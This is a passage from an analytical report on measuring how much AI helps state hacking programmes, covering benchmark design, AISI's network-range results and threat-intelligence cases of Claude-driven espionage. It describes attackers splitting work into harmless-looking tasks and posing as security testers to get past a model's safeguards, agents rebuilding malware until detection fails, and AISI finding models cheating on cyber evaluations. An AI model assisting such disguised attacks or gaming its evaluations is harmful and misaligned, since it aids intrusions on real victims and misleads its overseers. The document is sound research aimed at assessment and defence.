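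Harder tasks can make uplift easier to detect, but they can also exaggerate it. If experts succeeded 40% of the time without AI and 80% with it, 20 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. But a task can be hard for reasons that never come up in a real operation. An obscure code-breaking puzzle might defeat most operators but take a model a few seconds. A trial built on such puzzles would show a large uplift that no agency would get in practice.

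The choice of task can greatly change the result. Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the US government, had AI models look for a planted flaw in a small program and a genuine one in a large software library (*The Offensive Frontier*, 2026). Both American and Chinese models scored close to the maximum on the planted flaw. Nine leading models scored zero on the genuine one, and only Anthropic's frontier models found it. If people also found the first task easy and the second hard, a human trial with the planted flaw would hit a ceiling, where almost everyone succeeds with or without AI, and a trial with the genuine flaw could hit a floor, where almost everyone fails either way.

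Difficulty labels don't show whether a task measures elite skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the challenges Irregular had labelled Easy, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. Researchers could check a set of tasks by asking former operators how closely it matches their work. They could also test whether people with ten years' experience beat people with three when neither group has AI. If the more experienced group doesn't do better, the tasks probably don't measure what makes an operator elite.

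Evaluators are running out of tasks hard enough to test even the models themselves. Only 8 of the 70 short tasks AISI used to compare open-weight and closed models were at its expert level, which corresponds to ten or more years' experience. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's suite had six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and that Mythos Preview solved all six every time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, though OpenAI suspects that the model's exposure to old vulnerabilities inflated the score.

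### A baseline of secret tools

A strong agency's baseline includes private exploits and internal software that outsiders learn about mainly through leaks.

Suppose experts with public tools take 30 days to write a certain exploit, and 6 days with AI. A published trial would show a saving of 24 days. An agency whose private tools already cut the job to 8 days would save only 2 days by switching to AI. If the AI and the private tools together cut the job to 2 days, the agency would save 6. The model is the same in each case, and an outsider couldn't tell which saving applied.

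### Stealth and years of access

A spy service often wants to read a target's mail for years without anyone noticing. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) found that evaluations focus heavily on exploiting vulnerabilities and often overlook evasion (avoiding detection) and persistence (keeping access). The researchers work for Google DeepMind, and the model they tested is now old, but evaluations still often overlook these skills.

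Short tests are especially poor at measuring long-term stealth. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance of discovering an operation each month, and the operators use AI to cut that to 3%. Their chance of staying hidden for two years then rises from 29% to 48%. In a one-day test, the chance of discovery would fall from about 0.17% to 0.10%, and researchers would need more than 40,000 people per group to detect the difference. They could instead count the alerts each operator sets off, but a patient investigator can sometimes find an intrusion that set off very few.

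The limited evidence on evasion suggests it has improved less than other skills. On Irregular's short challenges, Astra succeeded in 100% of attempts at vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. If the same is true in real networks, Astra's advances help elite operators least with evasion, which is one of their top priorities. However, the suite has only 22 challenges, and Irregular did the work with OpenAI.

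### Models that a state has adapted

Evaluators usually test a model roughly as its developer supplies it, while a state can spend months building tools around it. In a study by Lin and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 53 points in ARTEMIS, scaffolding built for the study, 39 in OpenAI's Codex and 19 in CyAgent, a simpler research agent. But on Cybench, a standard set of capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5 did about equally well in ARTEMIS and CyAgent (49% and 46%). Someone who relied on Cybench alone would have missed most of what ARTEMIS added.

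Booz Allen found something similar on a defended test network, where Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with an attack harness (Booz Allen's term for scaffolding) performed about as well as the much stronger Claude Mythos. Booz Allen did not test Chinese or open-weight models with optimised harnesses, and AISI did not tune the open-weight models it tested. A state could use one of these models with an optimised harness today, a combination that no public test has covered.

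A state can also train a model on data that evaluators will never have, such as its own exploits, records of past operations or source code stolen from a software company. Public tests therefore probably underestimate what a state's version of a model can do. But uplift is measured against what the state's hackers can do without AI, and their secret tools raise that baseline too. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger, so they can't tell whether public tests underestimate or overestimate uplift.

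### Evidence from a hacking competition

Some public evidence does cover very skilled people. Hack The Box, which sells security training, ran a 72-hour competition with 36 challenges in November 2025. Its March 2026 report, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, compares 120 AI-assisted teams with 958 human-only teams.

| Teams compared | Solve rate of AI-assisted teams, relative to human-only teams | Speed of AI-assisted teams, relative to human-only teams |
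|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

Hack The Box concludes that AI makes elite teams much faster (3 to 4 times, in its summary) but not much more capable. That may be right, but the ratio of solve rates with and without AI, which falls for stronger teams, is weaker evidence for it than it looks. If AI raised one group's solve rate from 10% to 32% and a stronger group's from 32% to 54%, both would gain 22 points, but the ratio would fall from 3.2 to 1.69. Solve rates are also capped at 100%. The best AI-assisted team solved 32 of the 36 challenges, while the best human-only team solved all 36, so AI could not have improved that team's solve rate.

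Hack The Box also calculated the ratio of AI-assisted to human-only solve rates for each challenge and then took the mean, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few human-only teams solved. If 80% of AI-assisted teams and 40% of human-only teams solve one challenge, and 4% and 0.5% solve another, the ratios are 2 and 8. The mean is 5, although AI-assisted teams solve only about twice as many challenges overall. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, Hack The Box gives solve rates of 27% for AI-assisted teams and 16% for human-only teams, a ratio of about 1.7 even before it narrows the comparison to elite teams.

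The speed figures compare the median times of teams that solved each challenge. Like RAND's figures, they have the weakness of leaving out everyone who failed. They also depend on which average is used. AI-assisted teams were 43% faster by Hack The Box's medians, but Help Net Security reported that they were marginally slower on average across all solving teams.

Self-selection may also have favoured the AI-assisted teams. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group, it included only about six AI-assisted teams. The gain also varied by type of work, from 1.68 times in forensics to 5.15 times in secure coding, and a state operation would involve a different mix. The competition is reasonable evidence that AI can speed up strong teams, but it doesn't show how much AI would speed up a state programme.

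### AISI's 32-step network attack

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, is probably the test most often cited as evidence of expert-level hacking by AI. It begins after the attacker has gained initial access and ends with control of the whole network. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete run by any model.

| Results published | Model | Complete runs out of 10 |
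|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5, later result | 3 |
| August 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 |
| August 2026 | The two most reliable closed models | 6 and 7 |

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) used the first two results to argue that defenders' head start was disappearing. Ten runs are too few to rank models that closely, since a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 60%. The broader trend is clearer. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps. By August, the leading American models averaged 28.5, and four publicly released closed models had completed the attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British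 and American testing institutes. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed AISI's other range, an attack on an industrial control system called Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts.

The Last Ones, a simulated network, has no active defenders or alarms, and it has a built-in route to the end, which a real network may not have. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Evaluators also have to check how a model got its result, because AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

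Even a perfect score would not measure uplift to an expert. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours, which implies that a good operator can complete it without AI. A model's uplift depends on whether it succeeds where the expert would have failed. In the hypothetical cases below, the expert succeeds 90% of the time when working alone. When the model fails, the expert always notices and takes over.

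| Where the model fails | Model alone | Expert with model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wherever the expert would fail, and in some other cases | 70% | 90% | None |
| In cases unrelated to the expert's failures | 70% | 97% | 7 points |
| Everywhere except where the expert would fail | 10% | 100% | 10 points |

In the extreme case, the model that scores lowest when working alone gives an expert the largest uplift. Milder cases may be common. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, from late 2025, found that models often wrote correct commands and proposed sensible next steps, but were poor at planning a long intrusion or changing course when blocked. Such a model could do badly alone and still be very useful to an expert who supplies the plan.

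A high-scoring model can also help less than its score suggests, because the expert has to check its work. The best agent in Lin and colleagues' study outscored nine of the ten professionals, but two of its 11 findings were wrong. An operator who acts on a wrong finding in a defended network may expose the operation.

### Substitute measures

Since a large trial of elite operators is unlikely, assessors have to rely on narrower measures.

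One measure of uplift is the time or money that AI saves on bottleneck steps. Rodriguez and colleagues identified these steps in seven common types of attack, using incident data and experts' estimates of what each phase of past attacks had cost. They proposed testing how much a model reduces the time, skill and cost of each bottleneck. This method can show that a particular step has become easier, but the effect on the whole operation may still be small. AISI found that GPT-5.5 solved a reverse-engineering task (working out how a program functions without its source code) in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while an expert might need about 12 hours, according to the news site Digital Today. That is about 70 times faster, but it would save only 3% of the staff time in a 400-hour operation. The saving would matter far more if the operators had to finish the task before the target installed a patch.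 Operators can also use the saved time to run more operations rather than better ones, and that effect needs a separate estimate.

Small trials with former state operators could measure how long tasks take instead of whether the operators succeed. Each operator would do matched tasks with and without AI, and researchers would compare the times. If the ratio between the two times typically varied by a factor of two between operators, about a dozen operators would be enough to detect a halving of the time. These trials would provide the most direct public evidence of uplift to experts. Their main weaknesses are that former operators no longer have their agency's tools and that their skills may be out of date.

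Expert elicitation means asking specialists for structured estimates. Researchers might ask how many days each step takes now, how many it would take with a given model, and what the lowest and highest plausible answers are. They can also include questions with known answers and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. Elicitation helps identify bottlenecks and set a plausible range, and it can cover things that no short test can, such as two years of undetected access. But its results are informed opinions, not measurements, and RAND's experts disagreed most about these top-level attackers. OpenAI relied on both expert assessments and test results when it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra.

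Unlike outside researchers, a government can run a classified trial with serving operators and their real tools. Officials would then know both terms in the formula for uplift. Governments already do part of this work. For the Kimi K3 study, the British and American institutes tested American models with their system-level safeguards off, which ordinary customers can't do. But a classified trial would measure the government's own operators rather than a rival's, and outsiders couldn't check the result. An agency might also exaggerate the gain to win funding, or understate it to avoid restrictions on its tools. Publishing a single figure, such as the median time saved on writing an exploit, would help outside assessors without revealing how the operators work.

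Rates of zero-day discovery show whether a model can do work that used to require rare specialists. Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges use current software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found several zero-days. One let an attacker run commands on servers that used a popular database system. Another, in a browser, worked only because the testers had turned off the sandbox, a protective layer. Neither model solved any challenge labelled Elite, and Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

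The number of vulnerabilities a model finds for a state agency measures uplift only if the agency wouldn't have had them without the model. If a model finds 40 flaws in a year and the agency's own team would have found 30 of them anyway, the model adds 10. Those 10 could still be valuable if they affect targets the agency couldn't otherwise reach.

### Can anyone measure elite uplift?

Despite these obstacles, which mostly make small gains hard to detect, a very large uplift to elite operators would be visible even in a small group. If AI turned a month of exploit writing into a day, a test with a handful of former operators would be enough to show it. A tenfold speed-up would be very unlikely if a dozen operators took about as long with AI as without it on the tasks tested.

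No outsider can measure how much longer a rival's spies stay hidden because of AI, and AI companies see only part of what states do with their models. But an assessor can often give a range. In the earlier example, AI saved between 2 and 24 days on an exploit, depending on the agency's private tools. If a developer would restrict the model even at 2 days, or release it even at 24, the developer doesn't need to know what those tools are. If the decision depends on where in that range the true figure falls, the assessor at least knows what to ask a government that has tested its own operators.

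## Estimating what automation at scale gives a state programme

An agency whose experts can already write exploits and stay hidden may gain little from AI on any single operation. It could still gain a great deal if AI lets each expert run several operations in the time that one used to take. On this argument, a capable state is limited more by its experts' time than by their skill, so AI mainly lets it attack more targets.

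Cyberattacks played a fairly modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, though many experts had expected them to be decisive. In *Tipping the Scales* (2025), Withers, a researcher at the American think tank CNAS, sees this as a sign of how much labour such attacks need. A sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work, so a government can't easily time one to match an offensive. An agency with a fixed staff can also pursue only a few of its possible targets. Withers thinks sufficiently capable AI could remove that limit.

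The argument applies best to strong programmes. A weak one, such as the Lebanese operation described earlier, lacks skill as well as staff time, and AI might help it in much the same way as it helps a criminal. States can also buy staff time from contractors, as Chinese agencies did from i-Soon, so an assessor should compare AI with the extra contractors that the same money would hire.

### Which hours agents can take over

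The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a suspected Chinese-linked group that used AI agents to do its reconnaissance on targets including a Japanese technology firm. One agent program, Hexstrike, kept a running record of a target's exposed systems and chose which scanning tool to use next. Another, Strix, looked for weaknesses and checked whether they were real.

Vulnerability research is also repetitive. Google saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of similar prompts to analyse known flaws and test sample exploits. Google thinks the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI.

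Once a security product recognises malware, an operator has to alter the malware until the product stops recognising it. Two malware families used against Ukrainian organisations, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, contain AI-written filler code that makes them look harmless. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times, apparently only for this purpose. Google describes many of these efforts as experimental.

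Inside a network, AI agents can try each stolen password on each internal system and record which ones it opens. After the theft, they can translate and rank the files. This is useful to an agency that steals more mail than its linguists can read, even if it already has search software like i-Soon's.

Google's February edition called the benefits "productivity gains", and the May edition said that automation lets attackers assign their people to the strategic parts of a campaign. Google sells both AI models and security services, so it has a financial interest in how large this threat appears.

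### How far output can rise

If agents take over 85% of the operator hours in each operation and cost almost nothing to run, operators still have to do the remaining 15%. The same staff can therefore run at most 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times as many operations. Making the agents faster or cheaper would not raise this limit, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

Operators also have to check the agents' work, which takes hours they did not spend before. If *p* is the share of the original hours that agents take over, and *c* is the new checking time as a share of the original hours, then:

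> Maximum increase in operations = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *c*)

| Hours automated | No checking | Checking takes 5% | Checking takes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.0 times | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| 85% | 6.7 times | 5.0 times | 4.0 times |
| 90% | 10.0 times | 6.7 times | 5.0 times |

The result is very sensitive to *p*. Raising *p* from 80% to 90% doubles the ceiling, and nobody outside an agency can estimate *p* that precisely.

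Published figures for AI's share of the work can't be used as *p* either, because agents also do things that people would never have bothered to do. In an invented example, an operation takes 100 operator hours without AI, and agents could take over 60 of them. Because agents cost little to run, the team has them scan and test far more than before, and their work would have taken people 360 hours in total. The operators still spend 40 hours. AI now does 90% of the work, but each operator can run only 2.5 times as many operations, rather than the 10 times that a *p* of 90% would imply.

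Even if the ceiling is correct, it applies only to the operators. An agency also has to choose targets, maintain servers and false identities, read what it steals and get approval for operations that could cause a diplomatic crisis if discovered. Suppose an agency has a dozen operators who work a combined 20,000 hours a year, and each operation takes 2,000 of those hours. The table shows how many operations a year each part of this invented agency could support.

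| Part of the agency | Without AI | AI helps operators | AI helps operators and analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 10 | 66 | 66 |
| Analysts who read stolen material | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| Servers and false identities | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Target choice and approval | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Operations the agency can run** | **10** | **15** | **20** |

The operators could handle nearly seven times as much, but the agency's output only doubles. Some of the other limits will loosen too. Google saw APT27, a Chinese-linked group, use its Gemini model to speed up work on software that probably manages a network of relay devices for hiding where attacks come from. Approval is harder to automate, because officials have to take responsibility for the decision. An agency could approve operations in batches or let contractors decide, but this would lead to more mistakes.

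### GTG-1002: thirty targets and a handful of successes

The best-known figures on automation come from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group it calls GTG-1002 using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

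A human operator entered a target, and the group's scaffolding divided the attack into small tasks for separate copies of Claude. Each task looked harmless by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security firms testing defences. Claude mapped the target's systems, found weaknesses, wrote exploit code, tried stolen logins and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. The tools were mostly ordinary open-source ones, and the group's own programming went into connecting them.

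Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, then approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen logins and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic's online summary puts this at perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The full report gives times for two example stages:

| Stage | Claude | Human operator |
|---|---|---|
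| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

At that rate, someone who did nothing else for six hours could supervise both stages of 12 to 51 intrusions. The real number would be far lower, because these times exclude building the scaffolding, choosing targets and dealing with failures.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators down. It reported obtaining logins that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the group had to check its results. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. It thinks the group then passed its lasting access to other teams, which would mean each success created more work for people.

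Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", but its account doesn't set out the evidence, so the link to the state rests on Anthropic's judgement. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said China does not support hacking.

Outside experts also questioned Anthropic's account. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security researcher Daniel Card calling it "a marketing stunt". Kevin Beaumont, another researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same attacker. According to The Stack, the AI scientist Yann LeCun accused the company of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company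 Phobos Group, who doubted that attackers could get so much more from these models than everyone else does.

Several models have now completed AISI's 32-step network attack, which weakens Tentler's doubt as a general point about AI. But those tests can't confirm what happened in September 2025, and Beaumont's complaint still applies. Anthropic also had to correct its summary the day after publishing it, changing thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. An assessor can reasonably accept that the campaign took place and still treat the 80% to 90% figure as one company's rough estimate.

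### GTG-20006: malware that agents rebuild

The Russian case has better outside support. Anthropic describes GTG-20006 as an espionage group with at least one Russian-speaking operator, and says it automated much of its work between reconnaissance and data theft. The group mainly targeted Ukrainian officials and soldiers, European governments, and companies that make military drones.

The group's agents checked whether security products detected its malware. If one did, the agents changed, rebuilt and retested the malware, and they were designed to repeat this until nothing detected it. The finished version then went to a disposable server, ready for use. Other workflows researched and registered web domains, set up the phishing infrastructure, sent the emails and watched for victims. People still chose the targets, but otherwise they intervened mainly to refine the instructions behind these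 workflows.

Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the group's plans, reconnaissance and live operations. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the campaign "hit" more than 20, which makes all of them sound like victims. The confirmed thefts are still substantial:

- mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office
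- a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, which the group spent several days taking apart
- more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority

The group also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, which let it redirect guests' traffic to its own servers and offer the guests malware. Microsoft (2026) investigated these attacks separately under the name CaptiveCrunch and found that AI supported "a significant portion" of the operations. One of the group's programs contained detailed comments explaining how each part avoided Microsoft's detection, and Microsoft took the style of the comments as a sign that AI might have helped write the program.

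Microsoft assesses that the attackers belong to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. It bases this on similarities in technique and choice of victims. Anthropic says only that its attribution is consistent with public reports of that link. The two companies worked together on the investigation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. The attribution to a state is still firmer than in the GTG-1002 case, because Microsoft explained its reasoning and published traces that others can check.

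### GTG-10007: vulnerability research around the clock

GTG-10007 was a team of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha. Two were undergraduates at a Chinese university, and one of them was applying for an offensive hacking job at a security company. Anthropic found that the team had targeted about 50 organisations, including several governments.

The team's most productive work was searching for zero-days in network appliances, the devices that connect and protect a company's network. Agents unpacked an appliance's software, translated it into readable code and suggested where it might be flawed, using a knowledge base that grew over time. They then wrote exploits, tested them on a copy of the product in the team's laboratory and revised them until one worked. The team kept the working exploits for its own use. Saved notes let the agents resume where they had stopped, and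 some of the research continued while the team was away.

One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some may turn out to be harmless or already known, and the team might have found some of the real ones without AI. But even a few extra zero-days a month would be a lot for a team that included students. In separate research on a major security product, the team confirmed several previously unknown flaws in its own laboratory.

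The team also used AI to scale up other work. A lead agent divided reconnaissance among many others working in parallel, and thirteen agents collected public material, such as military doctrine and contract notices, on a schedule.

GTG-10007 is much less clearly part of a state programme. Anthropic calls it an espionage operation and says its collection matched state intelligence priorities, but does not name a sponsor. The operators scanned and probed foreign governments, and Anthropic reports that they obtained citizens' records from a Southeast Asian agency. But their hands-on intrusions targeted only victims in China. They could have been contractors, recruits in training or students building something to sell. The case is therefore better evidence of what a small, capable team can automate than of what a state has gained. A state's professionals could presumably do at least as much with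 the same model.

### Does greater efficiency make a state more effective?

Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, argues that people who expect AI to transform state hacking confuse efficiency with effectiveness. Efficiency means doing more with less, while effectiveness means reliably getting into the intended systems, achieving the attack's purpose there and avoiding detection. He thinks attack depends on deception and defence on detection, and that language models are good at detection but poor at deception. He argues that attackers gain less from AI as the stakes rise, and that the most advanced states may even become less effective because AI adds errors and recognisable patterns to careful work.

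GTG-1002's automated attacks failed against most targets, so a group that needed to enter one particular organisation would probably have failed. The attacks may have failed because they relied on open-source tools, which well-equipped defenders know how to spot.

The failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the same group would have done by hand. Suppose it would have attacked five of the 30 organisations manually and entered two, a success rate of 40%. If automation got it into four of the 30, its success rate fell to 13% but its successes doubled. A spy service that would value the mail of any of the 30 is better off. One that needs access to a specific ministry is worse off only if it takes its best people off that ministry. It doesn't have to, and automating attacks on routine targets would give those people more time to spend on the ministry.

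Maschmeyer's argument is stronger when applied to the value of the additional targets, because an agency normally attacks the most valuable ones first. If its ten best targets are worth 10 units each and the next 56 are worth 1 each, running 66 operations instead of 10 is 6.6 times the activity but raises the total value by only 56%, from 100 to 156 units. Anthropic similarly says that automation lowers an attacker's costs but leaves the potential payoffs largely unchanged, and that people directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it found.

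However, some minor targets are valuable because they give access to more important ones. GTG-20006 used hotel Wi-Fi suppliers, which hold few secrets of interest to the SVR, to reach travelling officials and drone makers. An agency with too few operators might never have tried this approach.

The evidence on deception is mixed. GTG-20006's agents rebuilt malware to get past security products, and GTG-10007's agents found unreported flaws, which counts against Maschmeyer's claim that models struggle to produce anything original. But none of the operations in Anthropic's report relied on an entirely new technique, and in Irregular's tests evasion was the skill that barely improved between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Maschmeyer's prediction also depends on defenders automating their work and patching faster. Many organisations do neither, so states could gain a good deal against them even if he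 is right about well-defended targets.

### More operations, more chances of discovery

Each operation gives defenders another chance to find the attacker's tools, and if several operations share those tools, finding them can expose every one of those operations. If each operation has a 3% chance of revealing a shared set of tools, the chance of discovery is 26% after ten operations and 87% after 66. To avoid this exposure, an elite service might attack less often than automation would allow. In one published risk model, the estimated number of attacks by elite spies is lower when they use AI.

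Detection sets a group back less when it can rebuild its malware with little labour. When a new detection rule caught a piece of GTG-20006's malware, the group's agents could replace it without weeks of an engineer's time. Its methods were harder to replace. Microsoft connected the hotel attacks to Midnight Blizzard partly because the phishing technique and choice of victims matched the group's earlier activity, and new code would have changed neither. The security firm ReliaQuest publicly described part of the campaign on 23 July 2026, about eleven weeks after the earliest hotel activity that Microsoft reports.

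When a state programme uses a foreign company's model, that company can see the work in progress. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts over about ten days, warned affected organisations and informed the authorities. It also learned that a member of GTG-10007 was going to job interviews. An intelligence service would normally consider it a disaster for a foreign company to know that much about its operators.

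In the published cases, some operators accepted this exposure rather than run a model on their own machines, perhaps because they thought the work was worth the risk or because they underestimated how much the company could see. These cases can't show how often the benefit outweighs the risk, since companies publish the most striking of the operations they caught.

### The quantities to estimate

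To estimate what automation gives a state programme, an assessor needs three numbers, each with and without AI: how many operations one operator can run in a year, how long each target takes, and what share of operations achieve their purpose. The cases provide only incomplete data on these.

| Quantity | GTG-1002 | GTG-20006 | GTG-10007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per operator | About 30 targets; number of operators unknown | More than 20 targets; number of operators unknown | About 50 targets; at least two operators |
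| Time per target | 7 to 30 minutes of human time for two example stages | Unknown | Unknown |
| Share that achieve their purpose | A handful of about 30 gave access | Mail from at least eight organisations; attempts unknown | At least three reported thefts or break-ins among about 50 targets |

None of the entries includes a figure for the same group without AI, so none measures uplift. The target counts also mix full intrusions with brief scans. To estimate operations per operator, an assessor could start from staffing figures in leaks and indictments, then apply the formula above with a low and a high value for each share.

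Time per target needs separate estimates for operators' hours and calendar days. Agents can cut the hours sharply while the days hardly change, because the attacker may still have to wait for an official to open an email or visit a hotel. Calendar time matters most to a military that wants an attack to coincide with an offensive, as in Withers' example, while a service that collects intelligence all year has more reason to care about operators' hours.

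The share of successful operations depends on what the agency wanted. Entering a network may be enough for someone stealing a customer database, but a service that wants to read a ministry's mail for years has barely begun. Multiplying this share by the number of operations shows whether greater volume makes up for lower quality:

> Successful operations per operator = operations per operator × share that achieve their purpose

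If an operator goes from two operations a year with a 60% success rate to eight with a 25% rate, successes rise from 1.2 to 2 a year. The agency would be worse off only if the success rate fell below 15%, assuming the additional targets are worth as much as the original ones.

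## Reading threat-intelligence reports as evidence

The public knows about GTG-1002 and GTG-10007 only because Anthropic caught them and chose to describe them. Most public evidence about how real attackers use AI comes from threat-intelligence reports, in which companies describe attackers they have observed. These reports cover real attacks on real victims, which no trial can do. But each company sees only some attackers, and only part of what they do.

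### What each publisher can see

An AI company sees the prompts people send to its own models and the answers they get, so it can watch an attacker prepare, sometimes before the victim knows anything. But it often can't tell whether the attack worked or what the attacker did with other tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different points in the same operation, so each company may see only part of it.

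An incident responder, a firm that investigates break-ins for clients, sees what the attacker did inside the network and what they took. But its cases come only from victims who noticed the intrusion and asked for help, and the victims' logs rarely show whether a person, a script or an AI agent ran a particular command.

A security firm sees what its products detect on customers' computers, networks and email accounts. Microsoft detected more than 46 million attacks that impersonated business contacts in 12 months, according to InfoCom's *Η AI επιταχύνει τις κυβερνοεπιθέσεις και αυξάνει την πίεση στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026). Such figures are good for following trends in common attacks but much less useful for studying a spy service that attacks twenty carefully chosen people.

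Google has several of these views. Its AI Threat Tracker reports draw on investigations by its incident-response firm Mandiant, activity on its Gemini model, and its own research. This sometimes lets the company connect a prompt to an attack. For example, Google saw a group it calls UNC6418 use Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, it saw the group target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

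The link between AI use and an attack was weaker for Temp.HEX, a China-based group that used Gemini and other AI tools to research people in Pakistan. Google saw no attack that followed directly from this research, although the group soon added similar targets in Pakistan to its campaign. The UNC6418 case is better evidence that AI contributed to a real operation. Neither case shows uplift, because both groups might have found the same information with a search engine.

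These publishers can see little of what a state does with a private model on its own machines. Incident responders who find an intrusion have to infer AI use from what the attacker left behind. In May 2026, Google had "high confidence" that criminals had used AI to find a zero-day and write an exploit for it, because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. A careful programmer would delete both. Finding no sign of AI in an elite operation is therefore very weak evidence that the operators didn't use it.

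### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Most threat-intelligence reports describe a few striking cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) instead analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators found the accounts. They are only some of the accounts Anthropic banned in that period, because the researchers needed cases with enough detail to classify.

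The researchers classified the activity with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods run by the American non-profit MITRE. It sorts techniques under 14 tactics, such as initial access and lateral movement. They summarised what each account had done and matched the summary to the catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations.

They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up three parts:

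| Part of the score | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 to 35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, threat-intelligence signals about the account, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0 to 35 | The model's capacity to help with the requested harm; use through an API or an agentic coding tool such as Claude Code |
| Impact | 0 to 30 | Actual or potential consequences, as judged by automated safety classifiers and investigators |

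Security specialists traditionally multiply these three factors, so a zero for any one makes the risk zero. Suppose someone writes working malware and scores 25 for threat and 25 for vulnerability, but gets zero for impact because investigators know of no victim. The person's score is 50 with addition and zero with multiplication. Guru and colleagues chose addition because they wanted to know which accounts deserve attention, and they acknowledge that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

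| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accounts at medium risk or higher | 33% in the first half-year, 56% in the second |
| Accounts that used AI to develop malware | 560 (67%) |
| Accounts that used AI to disguise files or code | 65% |
| Accounts that used AI for lateral movement | 54 (6.5%) |
| Average score, all accounts | 46.8 |
| Average score, accounts that used AI for lateral movement | 56.4 |
| Correlation between technical skill and the rest of the score | 0.28 |
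| Accounts that misused Claude Code | 80% |

Lateral movement appears in 6.5% of the accounts but makes up only 0.7% of the observations, so someone could make it look about nine times rarer by counting observations instead of accounts in the same data.

Guru and colleagues conclude that the attackers who get the most uplift stand out because they use Claude for hands-on work inside a victim's network, and that they are not necessarily the most skilled. Most accounts use Claude to prepare. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, yet it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. The researchers attribute its higher score to its scaffolding.

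### What the risk score can support

A correlation of 0.28 is weak. Differences in skill account for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score. The finding would be important if that score measured uplift, because an attacker's tier would then be a poor predictor of how much AI helps them.

The score measures how worrying an account is. An expert who would have stolen a database anyway can get the same points for impact as a novice who could not have stolen it without Claude, although Claude did not raise the expert's chance of success and greatly raised the novice's. Intent and efforts to avoid detection also earn points, but neither measures what the model added.

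The skill grades are uncertain as well, because Claude assigned them after examining each person's prompts and use of tools. An expert who gives an agent short, casual orders may look like a novice. A novice whose agent writes sophisticated code may look like an expert. Random errors of this kind make a correlation look weaker than it is:

> Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

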